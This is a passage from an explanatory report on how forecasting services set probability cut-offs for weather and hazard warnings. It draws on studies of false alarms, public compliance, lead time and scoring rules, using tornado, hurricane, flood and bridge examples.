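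Developers can also train a model specifically to be calibrated for extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that leading statistical and machine-learning methods gave unreliable probabilities for extreme wind speeds in the United Kingdom. Changing the quantity that the models minimise in training made those probabilities more reliable but made the probabilities for ordinary winds less reliable. A service that warns of gales may accept that trade-off, but a wind farm operator, whose cut-offs concern ordinary wind speeds, would be better off with the original model.

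## False alarms, trust and the case for a higher cut-off

Calibrated probabilities and a well-chosen cut-off prevent losses only if people act on the alerts. Where protection is cheap and the possible loss is large, the cost–loss rule gives a low cut-off and therefore many false alarms. Yet services often wait for more certainty. Roulston and Smith wrote in 2004 that the UK Met Office used a 60% cut-off for early warnings of severe weather. Under the usual formula, that cut-off is optimal only if a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss.

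Roulston and Smith suggest that a higher cut-off might benefit the public. People who have lived through several false alarms may ignore the next warning, so a service might prevent more damage by warning less often. Some forecasters might also choose a higher cut-off to avoid embarrassment.

### A model in which people stop listening

Roulston and Smith add one quantity to the cost–loss model. The compliance rate, q, is the probability that a user who receives a warning acts on it. Without a warning, the expected cost is still pL. With one, the user pays C with probability q and otherwise takes a chance on the loss:

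expected cost after a warning = qC + (1 − q)pL.

The next step is to average this over all forecasts. Suppose the forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the service warns at a cut-off of t. If c stands for the cost–loss ratio, the average cost as a share of the loss is

J = 1/2 − q × (1 − t) × ((1 + t) / 2 − c).

The 1/2 is the cost if nobody ever acts. The service warns on a share 1 − t of occasions. Each warning a user obeys saves (1 + t) / 2 − c on average, the average chance of the loss minus the cost of protection.

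If q is the same at every cut-off, the best cut-off is still c. A public that ignores half of all warnings gets half the benefit, but the service has no reason to warn less often.

That changes if people comply more when false alarms are rarer. The simplest version is q = t, so that 10% of people respond to a service that warns at 10%, and 60% respond to one that warns at 60%. Replacing q with t and setting the derivative of J to zero gives

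3t² − 4ct + 2c − 1 = 0.

For a cost–loss ratio of 10%, the solution is a cut-off of about 59%. The table compares the results at this cut-off with those at other cut-offs and with those for a public that always complies.

| Cut-off | False alarm ratio | Average cost if compliance equals the cut-off | Average cost if everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
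| 59% | 21% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Raising the cut-off from 10% to 59% reduces the average cost from 46% to 33% of the loss, or from €46,000 to €33,000 for the contractor with €100,000 at stake. If protection costs almost nothing, the best cut-off is 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the Met Office's 60% and suggest that imperfect compliance might justify the Met Office's figure.

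The last column shows the risk in following this advice. If people would have complied anyway, the same change more than doubles their costs. The result therefore depends on how steeply compliance rises as false alarms become rarer, and the simple version makes it rise very steeply. With evenly spread probabilities, q = t means that

compliance = 1 − 2 × false alarm ratio.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still take shelter. If each one-percentage-point cut in the false alarm ratio raised compliance by two points, nobody would respond to warnings that were false half the time.

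### Why the gain is small for rare events

Roulston and Smith describe the true relationship between compliance, q, and the cut-off, t, as poorly understood, and they don't present q = t as realistic. They also try a more flexible version, q = t^λ, in which λ measures how intolerant users are of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always complies, and when λ is 1, compliance equals the cut-off.

A higher cut-off helps most when protection is very cheap, confident forecasts are common and users are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost–loss ratio of 1% and a λ of about 0.2, the best cut-off is about 30%, and it more than halves the average cost. The largest possible saving falls to about 30% at a ratio of 10%, and there is little to gain at a ratio of 50%.

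Such favourable conditions are rare in severe-weather forecasting. When Roulston and Smith combine their exponential curve for rare events with very intolerant users, the gain falls below 5%. Those users respond only if the service limits its warnings to near-certain events, and its forecasts are almost never that certain. The Met Office's 60% cut-off would suit users with a λ above 1 and possibly above 3, for whom a higher cut-off saves least.

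With the contractor's costs, a new cut-off can achieve little. The table applies the model to the exponential curve with a base rate of 10% and λ = 1.

| Policy | Average cost per forecast |
|---|---|
| Never protect | €10,000 |
| Warn at 10%, and everyone complies | €6,320 |
| Warn at 10%, and compliance is 10% | €9,630 |
| Warn at 20%, and compliance is 20% | €9,460 |

The best cut-off is now 20% instead of 59%. Poor compliance costs €3,310 per forecast, and moving the cut-off recovers only €170 of it. A service in this position would gain far more by finding another way to persuade people to act.

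The model also leaves out how people influence each other. Roulston and Smith point out that a household may evacuate because its neighbours do, and that recent false alarms may matter more than old ones. In that case the best cut-off would change over time.

### Tornado casualties and false alarms

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms. They used differences in false alarm ratios across the United States to model casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

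This is serious but indirect evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties, but not on whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the model missed. For example, an area where tornadoes are hard to see on radar could have both more false alarms and worse warnings when a tornado does strike.

Even if the result is correct, it does not support a higher cut-off. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by giving up detections to reduce false alarms, or by doing the reverse.

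### Actual and perceived false alarms

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had had tornado warnings, asking them within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. However, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

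That is odd if people stop responding because they remember false alarms. They may be reacting to experiences they can't put into a number, or the county's false-alarm ratio may reflect something else about the county. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, but it does not tell the public afterwards. Some of the people surveyed counted any warning where their own property had not been at risk, while others thought of sirens that went off by accident.

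Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even wider gap between actual and perceived false alarm ratios. In the summer of 2016, they surveyed 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states through four online surveys. On average, respondents put the false alarm ratio in their area at 39%, but the average for their counties over the previous five years was about 87 to 88%. The perceived and actual ratios were practically uncorrelated.

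Unlike Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues found no clear link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and whether people had acted on a tornado alert. The number of warnings a county had received also made no clear difference. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each extra percentage point in the perceived ratio.

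This association does not show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter, because sheltering could instead raise the false alarm ratio they perceive. Someone who has spent an hour in a bathroom while no tornado came has good reason to remember the false alarm. An earlier survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, found the opposite association, in which people who perceived more false alarms sheltered less.

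The lack of a link with actual false-alarm ratios is also weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because the respondents' counties had received only 12 or 13 warnings each on average. If every county had the same underlying ratio of 88%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between counties. The observed standard deviation was 14 to 15 points, so a good part of the variation was probably chance, which would make a real effect hard to detect.

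When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would change their behaviour, about 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People also reported feeling relief and gratitude when a tornado didn't arrive, with no detectable increase in anger. These are statements about intentions, but they suggest that the public doesn't resent every false alarm.

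Raising the cut-off can also damage trust, because it leads to more misses. In a 2015 study, Ripberger and colleagues linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière, which experts later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism after services failed to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. Roulston and Smith's compliance rate depends only on the cut-off and always rises with it, so it leaves out the trust that people lose after a miss.

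### Changing the false alarm ratio in an experiment

An experiment can change the false alarm ratio while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. The 354 participants paid $1,000 to salt, or a $5,000 penalty if they didn't salt and the roads froze (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). The right cut-off was therefore a 20% chance of freezing.

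Some of the students received advice from a decision aid with a cut-off of 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Cut-off for advice to salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 |
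| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 |

The last column shows results for students who saw the advice without a probability. The results are based on the chance of freezing rather than the actual weather, so luck did not affect them.

Across all the groups given advice, students complied less and made worse decisions with the 10% cut-off than with the 20% one. LeClerc and Joslyn describe this as, to their knowledge, the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. But the 10% advice was also worse, since following it meant salting on nights when the expected penalty was less than the price of salt. Students who ignored it on those nights made the right choice. The lower compliance may therefore reflect sound judgement as well as lost trust.

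Raising the cut-off from 20 to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, compliance dropped, perhaps because the aid now missed most of the freezing nights. The choices of students who received advice matched it 5% more often than the choices of students without advice at the 10% cut-off, 11% more often at 20%, 10% more often at 30% and no more often at 40%. Compliance therefore did not rise in proportion to the cut-off.

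The table also shows why a higher cut-off does little for credibility when events are hard to predict. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 40% lowered the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 53%, but it increased missed freezes from 2 to 11. Most users would notice the additional missed freezes, but few would notice the drop in the false alarm ratio.

The experiment tested only psychology students playing for small prizes. Even the group with the fewest false alarms had more false alarms than hits, so the experiment can't show how people would respond if a service reduced its false-alarm ratio from 60% to 10%. Research on alarms in cars is also inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable, but some earlier simulator studies had found that more false alarms reduced compliance.

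### American tornado warnings after 2011

The National Weather Service appears to have raised its cut-off for tornado warnings in 2012. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined the record from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they touched down rose from about a quarter in the late 1980s to 70% in 2011, then fell to 53% in 2013 and 50% in 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell in 2012, after declining only slowly for decades.

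Brooks and Correia used the two bell curves of signal detection theory and found that the distance between the curves, which measures skill, stayed about the same. The amount of evidence that forecasters required before they warned had changed. A loss of skill would have reduced detections without reducing false alarms. For warnings like those of 2008 to 2011, a change in the required evidence changes the probability of detection by about twice as many percentage points as the false alarm ratio.

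We can estimate the size of the shift with the formula for inferring an unstated cut-off. From 2008 to 2011, forecasters warned of 66% of tornadoes in advance, with a false alarm ratio of about 0.75. From 2013 to 2016, they warned of 51%. Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in 10% of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning. If so, and if skill stayed constant, the implied cut-off rose from about 12% to about 18%. This means that forecasters went from treating a miss as about seven times as bad as a false alarm to between four and five times as bad. Assuming a value other than 10% changes these figures, but the cut-off still rises.

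Brooks and Correia rule out other explanations. A slight change in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in detections. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing forecasters to reduce false alarms, performed much as before. The timing fits the calls for fewer false alarms that followed the disasters of spring 2011, especially the tornado in Joplin, Missouri. However, this link is inferred from the record, and Brooks and Correia do not cite an order to raise the cut-off. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, also report that detections and false alarms both fell from 2012 in an analysis by region.

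Forecasters also began to issue most warnings for about 30 minutes instead of 45, which complicates the comparison because shorter warnings catch fewer tornadoes. Brooks and Correia consider this change less important than the higher cut-off.

The change also reduced lead times, though by less than the official average suggests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that this average fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015. It counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes, so part of the fall came from missed tornadoes. Among tornadoes with advance warning, the average was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

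Some forecasters welcomed the trade-off. The Alabama television meteorologist James Spann told the newspaper he had no problem with losing a little lead time to reduce false alarms. The extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, which limits the harm. But we can't tell from the record whether people became more willing to respond, which was the purpose of reducing false alarms. If Simmons and Sutter are right that the two effects are about equal, the change may have had little overall effect on the number of deaths.

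### Stating the probability instead

To try to protect its credibility without missing more events, a service can tell people how likely an event is. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, some students saw the chance of freezing beside the advice. With the correct 20% cut-off, showing the probability reduced their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night and increased compliance. Raising the cut-off to 30% without showing the probability saved only $16.

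Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar advantage in a game with 100 rounds. In each round, students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens and the average chance of a loss was 50%, so it made sense not to pay unless a forecast indicated a higher risk. These are the results for that version, with 30 students in each group.

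| Information | Protected when they should | Took the risk when they should |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A recommendation alone worked well for telling people that they need not act, but much less well for getting them to pay for protection, which is the main task of a warning. Students became less willing to depart from the default as wrong forecasts accumulated, and this effect was more than 50% larger when they saw only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok counted misses as well as false alarms among the wrong forecasts, so the result is about errors in general.

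In a second study, researchers explained to students how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability. The explanation was a poor substitute for the probability itself. A town that publishes the reasoning behind its 20% cut-off should therefore still put the current probability in each warning.

People may also want earlier warnings than they get. In *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, Ugarov (2023) surveyed Americans in tornado-prone states about warnings that give a probability. In the online survey, 59% said they would respond to a 10% chance of a tornado within ten miles, and in the postal survey, 60% said they would respond to a 20% chance. Ugarov puts the average chance behind an existing yes-or-no warning at about 35% for an area of that size. The comparison is loose because some warnings already go out below that average and "respond" includes looking for more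 information. Still, people who would respond at 10%, even if only by checking the news, do not seem very intolerant of false alarms.

Ugarov estimates that stating probabilities would be worth $76 million to $139 million more per year than yes-or-no warnings, counting lives, injuries and time spent sheltering. The estimate calls for caution because it relies on what people say they would do, and the road staff who agreed on a 10% cut-off in a workshop then waited for much higher probabilities before acting.

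Roulston and Smith go further and recommend that forecasters issue only probabilities unless they are prepared to state and defend their assumptions about users' costs and tolerance. A public service that still needs warning levels can describe them as degrees of risk rather than predictions. The 2026 eruption study suggests this because people lose trust fastest when they read an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps turning out wrong.

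Stating the probability doesn't fully remove the cry-wolf effect. In *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment on how farmers use probabilistic forecasts, farmers who experienced false alarms trusted the forecasts less, did worse in later rounds and would pay less for a real forecast service. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since repeated false alarms are evidence that the probabilities are too high, but a single dry day after a 30% forecast is almost no evidence of that. A service could help people judge whether its probabilities are accurate by publishing, beside each warning, how often the event had followed its earlier forecasts with the same probability.

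## How cut-offs change with lead time and new forecasts

A forecasting service issues new forecasts every few hours, so a user who still has time can act now, decide not to act, or wait for the next forecast. The cost–loss rule assumes that every forecast is the last one, and a rule with one fixed cut-off does not account for the option of waiting.

### The value of waiting

Suppose that protecting a site costs 10 today or 20 tomorrow, and that an unprotected flood costs 100. Today's forecast gives a 15% probability of a flood. Tomorrow's forecast has a one in four chance of raising that to 60%, and otherwise will lower it to zero. Today's cost–loss ratio is 10%, which is below the 15% probability, so under the ordinary rule the site should be protected now.

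| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Protect today | 10 |
| Never protect | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Wait, and protect tomorrow if the probability is 60% | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |

Waiting is the cheapest plan even though the price of protection doubles overnight, because three times out of four the user will not have to pay it. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the new information. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to be 15% again, protection would not be worth its new price of 20, and a user who waited would face an expected loss of 15, so the best plan would be to act today at a price of 10.

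Only tomorrow's price changes in the next table. The table also gives each day's cut-off for acting, assuming that tomorrow's forecast will always be either 60% or zero. If today's probability is p, the chance of a 60% forecast tomorrow is p / 0.6. Today's cut-off is the value of p at which waiting costs 10.

| Price tomorrow | Expected cost of waiting at 15% | Better choice at 15% | Cut-off today | Cut-off tomorrow |
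|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | Wait | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | Wait | 30% | 20% |
| 30 | 7.5 | Wait | 20% | 30% |
| 40 | 10 | Either | 15% | 40% |
| 50 | 12.5 | Protect today | 12% | 50% |

Acting now becomes the better choice once tomorrow's price passes 40. The last two columns show that the cut-off can be higher or lower at a long lead time. The user should require a higher probability before acting today if protection will cost little more tomorrow, and a lower one if the price will rise steeply.

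Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, give a general condition for two forecasts. Their example is an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event on Thursday at a cost of C₂, or on Friday at a higher cost of C₁. Bad weather at an event that goes ahead causes a loss of L. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if

C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L.

The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting. p′ is the chance, judged on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will justify cancelling, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if it does not. In the flood example, p′ is 0.25 and p̂ is zero, so the expected cost of waiting is 5.

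Thursday's probability of bad weather does not appear in the condition, although both p′ and p̂ depend on it. The organiser also has to know how much the forecast may change by Friday. Forecasters should not expect the probability to rise or fall on average, because today's forecast should already include any change they expect. In the flood example, today's 15% is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts.

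Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones: use only the early forecast, use only the late forecast, or apply the ordinary cost–loss rule to each in turn. In 10,000 simulated cases, none of the simpler rules beat it. They then tested the rules on real temperature forecasts for 2,760 summer days in Stockholm, issued 108 and 36 hours ahead. The new rule was usually best, but applying the ordinary rule twice did better at some settings where late cancellation cost 50 or 60% of the loss. Jewson and colleagues attribute most of these exceptions to chance. In these tests, "bad weather" meant heat that occurred on 30% of days, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

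### Two cut-offs and a level between them

In the flood example, watching the forecast was free, so waiting was always at least as good as deciding never to act. If waiting means keeping a crew on call overnight at a cost of 1, and protecting tomorrow costs 20, the expected costs are 100p for ignoring the threat, 1 + 33p for waiting and 10 for protecting today. Ignoring the threat is cheapest when p is below 1.5%, waiting is cheapest from 1.5% to 27%, and protecting today is cheapest above 27%.

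This gives a middle warning level a clear purpose. Green means the threat is not worth watching, and red means users should act. Yellow or amber means they should check the next forecast and make cheap preparations that will let them act on it quickly. The National Weather Service's "SET" label for winter storm watches has the same meaning. If no better forecast will arrive before the deadline for acting, a middle level needs another purpose, such as prompting a cheap partial measure like moving the contractor's machinery.

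Medicine has a well-known version of this rule. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended their therapeutic threshold to doctors who can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below one probability of disease, treats without testing above a second, and tests in between. Let F be the regret from treating a healthy patient, M the regret from leaving a sick one untreated, and T the cost or harm of the test. If a share s of sick patients and a share f of healthy ones test positive, the two cut-offs are

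lower = (fF + T) / (fF + sM)

upper = ((1 − f)F − T) / ((1 − f)F + (1 − s)M).

For an invented disease with M = 9 and F = 1, the cut-off without a test would be 10%. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

| Cost or harm of the test | Withhold treatment | Test | Treat without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 2% | 2 to 47% | Above 47% |
| 0.5 | Below 7% | 7 to 22% | Above 22% |
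| 0.72 or more | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |

A safe and accurate test makes the middle range wide, and a harmful one can eliminate it. The same reasoning applies to warnings, except that the next forecast is usually free. But waiting for it loses time, which can make protection more expensive or impossible.

### Sequences of cut-offs for hurricanes and bridges

Someone watching a hurricane faces this choice many times. In 1990, Murphy and Ye published a time-dependent cost–loss model in which protection becomes more expensive and forecasts more accurate as the event approaches. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, applied the idea to hurricanes, using historical tracks to estimate where a storm might move next.

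A related conference paper by Regnier and Harr, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, sets out the decision rule. Every six hours the user chooses between protecting and waiting, and protection is final. The user should prepare if

C < pL − value of waiting.

In the flood example, waiting saves 10 compared with never protecting, so the right-hand side is 15 − 10 = 5. This is less than today's price of 10, so the user should wait. When many forecasts are still to come, the user starts the calculation at the last moment when protection is possible and works backwards, finding the best choice at each step for every position the storm might reach.

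In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, this planning saved up to 8% compared with applying the ordinary rule afresh to each forecast. That saving is modest, but it does not require better forecasts. Regnier and Harr stress that the savings depend on each user's options and costs.

A large city takes so long to evacuate that officials may have little opportunity to wait for new forecasts. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* considers officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes. With typical evacuation times, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90% will be.

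Faster evacuation would let these officials decide later, with a better forecast. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to estimate the benefit. In some regions where officials decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in evacuation time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Adding buses and traffic lanes can therefore reduce false alarms without the increase in misses that comes from raising the cut-off.

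Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) apply sequential cut-offs to bridges in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*. In their model, a manager decides at regular intervals whether to close a bridge or leave it open. Closing has a known expected cost. Leaving it open avoids disruption and provides more sensor data, but the bridge may collapse before the next check. The manager should close the bridge when closing has a lower expected cost than leaving it open and making the best possible decisions later.

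At each check, the method uses the latest sensor readings to update the estimated condition of the bridge. It then simulates many possible futures, including future sensor readings, and calculates the average total cost of each possible cut-off. The manager closes the bridge if the predicted risk of failure reaches the cut-off with the lowest average cost. The cut-off therefore changes from one check to the next as the costs and the uncertainty change.

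In Li and colleagues' two case studies, a fractured truss member and a ruptured cable, this moving cut-off produced warnings before severe consequences occurred. They also report a theoretical result that its expected cost is no higher than that of any fixed cut-off. The method has to calculate expected cost from assumed costs and a model of how the bridge deteriorates, so a simple fixed cut-off could do better if either is badly wrong. With a moving cut-off, a new alert may also reflect a change in the rule instead of a change in the risk, a drawback that Sarlin and von Schweinitz identified in crisis warning. The public, unlike a bridge manager, usually cannot look up which of the two has changed.

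### Lead time in public warnings

Public services need simpler rules that they can publish in advance. Taggart and Wilke propose a separate risk matrix for each of three periods before the event. In their example, the long-range matrix allows only yellow warnings, while the mid-range and short-range matrices also allow orange and red. For the same severity and likelihood, the warning level either stays the same or rises as the event approaches.

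They illustrate this with heavy rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland on 17 December 2023. The long-range matrix applied two days ahead, the mid-range matrix one day ahead and the short-range matrix on the day itself. At Cairns, the severity threshold for extreme rain was 415 mm in 24 hours. Early on 17 December, a curve fitted to the ECMWF ensemble gave a 15% chance of exceeding that threshold, which corresponded to an orange warning. The same probability two days earlier would have meant only a yellow warning. Cairns received 370 mm, which counted as severe but not extreme.

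The example shows how the matrices work, but one storm is not enough to tell whether they improve warnings. On the coast between Port Douglas and Cooktown, all three forecast systems mostly missed the heavy rain at every lead time, and no choice of matrix could have corrected for that.

In all three matrices, a 10% chance of at least moderate rain is enough for a yellow warning even at long range, but the higher levels are held back until closer to the event. That makes sense if orange and red call for actions that people can leave until the last day, but not for a town that needs two days to evacuate. It can also mislead people, because the warning may rise from yellow to orange when the forecast has not changed. A service that uses such a matrix should say whether a warning rose because the danger has grown or because the event is closer.

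Another reason to use a higher cut-off at long lead times is that a service may later have to retract an early warning. Taggart and colleagues tested this on automated and official rainfall forecasts for New South Wales. Their hypothetical service warned one day ahead if the chance of more than 50 mm exceeded 25%, and could also warn two days ahead. They assumed that retracting an early warning was 15 times as bad as warning only one day ahead. The best cut-off for the early warning was 35% for the automated forecast and 40% for the official one. The automated forecast also had the lower total penalty, because it changed less from one day to the next.

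The penalty is 15 for an early warning that the service retracts (F) and 1 for failing to give early notice (M). By the formula F / (F + M), the service should therefore warn early only if it is at least 15 / 16, or 94%, sure that it will still be warning the next day. These penalties take no account of whether the rain arrives. A false alarm that stays in force on both days carries no penalty, and early notice counts the same whether the day brings disaster or stays dry. The formula gives a cut-off once a service has decided how much it wants to avoid retractions, but the figure of 15 is only an illustration.

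American winter storm alerts work the other way, with a lower cut-off for the watch than for the later warning. The two approaches are compatible because a watch is only an instruction to prepare. If a service gives the same instruction at every lead time, it has reason to require more certainty for earlier messages, as long as people can still act in time on a later warning. A lower cut-off is appropriate when the early instruction is less demanding.

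### Between watch and warning

American forecasters have had little guidance on severe thunderstorms for the hours between a watch, issued when dangerous storms are possible, and a warning, issued for a particular storm. In *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with two machine-learning models trained on output from an experimental thunderstorm ensemble. The models estimate the chance of a tornado, damaging wind or large hail within 36 km of a point, two to six hours ahead.

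Flora and colleagues used data from 108 days between 2019 and 2023 and kept 33 of those days for testing. Both models did better than a carefully calibrated forecast based on rotation in the simulated storms, especially at higher probabilities. The model with the best scores, which combines many decision trees, never gave a probability above 60%, while the neural network went up to 100%.

The choice of model therefore limits the choice of cut-off. A service that required 80% confidence would never issue an alert from the model with the best scores, whereas one with a cut-off of 30% could use either model. The best-scoring model's low maximum probability need not be a fault, since a forecaster may rarely have good reason to be more than 60% confident several hours ahead. The neural network's higher probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated.

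The forecasts are also too broad for a family to use in deciding when to take shelter. In earlier work by Flora and colleagues, models for areas with a radius of 9 or 18 km had little or no skill. But a chance of severe weather within 36 km suits a middle warning level, at which a hospital should check its staffing or a festival should review its evacuation plan. The models were trained only on warm-season storms, so they may do worse in winter.

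### Levels that flicker

When a probability stays close to a cut-off, small changes can switch the warning on and off. Suppose the true chance of more than 30 mm of rain is 25%, exactly the amber cut-off on the illustrative ladder. The estimate from a 50-member ensemble is then about equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off. If successive ensembles were independent, the warning colour would change at about half of the updates, even though the outlook stayed the same. In practice, successive ensembles share much of their information, so the colour changes less often, but it can still switch back and forth.

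One remedy is to make the probabilities steadier. In their Stockholm tests, Jewson and colleagues calibrated each forecast using both the new forecast and the previous one. If the old forecast still contains useful information, this can remove some needless changes and improve accuracy.

A service can also use one cut-off for raising an alert and a lower one for cancelling it. Taggart and Wilke suggest this to reduce "flip-flops", in which a service issues a warning, cancels it and then issues it again. If the service in the rain example raises amber at 25% but cancels it only below 15%, it will cancel on about 5% of ensemble updates instead of about half.

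The lower cut-off can cost the user money because it sometimes keeps the alert in force when the user would do better to stop protecting. For example, a user with €100,000 at stake who pays €25,000 for each period of protection has an ideal cut-off of 25%. The table shows this user's extra expected loss from continuing protection for one more period.

| Current probability | Extra expected loss |
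|---|---|
| 24% | €1,000 |
| 20% | €5,000 |
| 15% | €10,000 |

Stopping and restarting can be more expensive than this. If taking the protection down and putting it back costs €10,000, the user at 20% should keep it up whenever the next forecast is more than 50% likely to restore the warning. For such users, the second cut-off reduces costs as well as confusion. A school that loses one day of teaching for each day it closes loses nothing extra by reopening and closing again, so an alert that lasts too long only increases the teaching it loses.

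Another method is to wait until the probability has passed the cut-off more than once. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, tried this for South Korean expressways, mainly to reduce false alarms. These are their results for forecasts six hours ahead:

| Rule | Share of icing events detected | False alarms per station per day | Median notice |
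|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast above the cut-off | 80% | 3.57 | 246 minutes |
| One forecast above a higher cut-off | 70% | 2.14 | 229 minutes |
| Two forecasts in a row above the cut-off | 55% | 1.47 | 208 minutes |

The two-forecast rule had the fewest false alarms but also missed the most icing. Yi and Seo do not compare it with a single-forecast rule that also detects 55% of the icing, so a higher cut-off alone might have done as well. The European flood service used a similar rule and later dropped it. When misses are worse than false alarms, a lower cut-off for cancelling is safer than a repeat requirement, because it delays only the end of a warning, not the start.

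How much trust a service loses by reversing itself is uncertain. Taggart and Wilke recommend fewer flip-flops to maintain trust but give no measurements of the effect, and the heavy penalty for retractions in New South Wales was an assumption. Research on false alarms is only a rough guide, because a warning cancelled in advance may annoy people less than one that stays in force until nothing happens. After a cancellation, people know the danger has passed and can stop taking precautions.

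Some reversals are also unavoidable. In the flood example with a price of 20 tomorrow, a user should act today at 30%. Half of all 30% forecasts would fall to zero the next day, even though the forecasts are calibrated. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, argue that forecast providers should consider publishing information on how their forecasts tend to change. A service could then state in its early warnings that it cancels about half of them the next day. This would help users decide whether to wait, and cancellations would surprise them less.

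## Scoring alerts without rewarding the wrong cut-off

Every score for yes-or-no alerts implies a cut-off, the probability above which issuing an alert improves the expected score. If a service judges its forecasters by a score whose cut-off differs from the published one, forecasters who care about their results have a reason to depart from the published rule.

### The cut-offs built into common scores

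The 1,000 invented rain forecasts give these results on five common measures:

| Cut-off | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Accuracy | Critical success index | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is the share of all days on which the forecast was right. The critical success index leaves out quiet days without an alert and equals hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). The Peirce score, also called the true skill statistic, is the probability of detection minus the share of quiet days that had an alert. The forecasts are the same at every cut-off, but detection and the Peirce score are best at 10%, the critical success index at 25%, and accuracy and the false alarm ratio at 50%.

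Taggart and colleagues work out how forecasters would act if they tried to score well on several of these measures. A forecaster gets the best probability of detection by always warning and the best false alarm ratio by never warning. Using both measures together doesn't give forecasters a rule for when to warn, and often doesn't show which set of warnings is better. After 2012, for example, American tornado warnings had a worse probability of detection but a better false alarm ratio.

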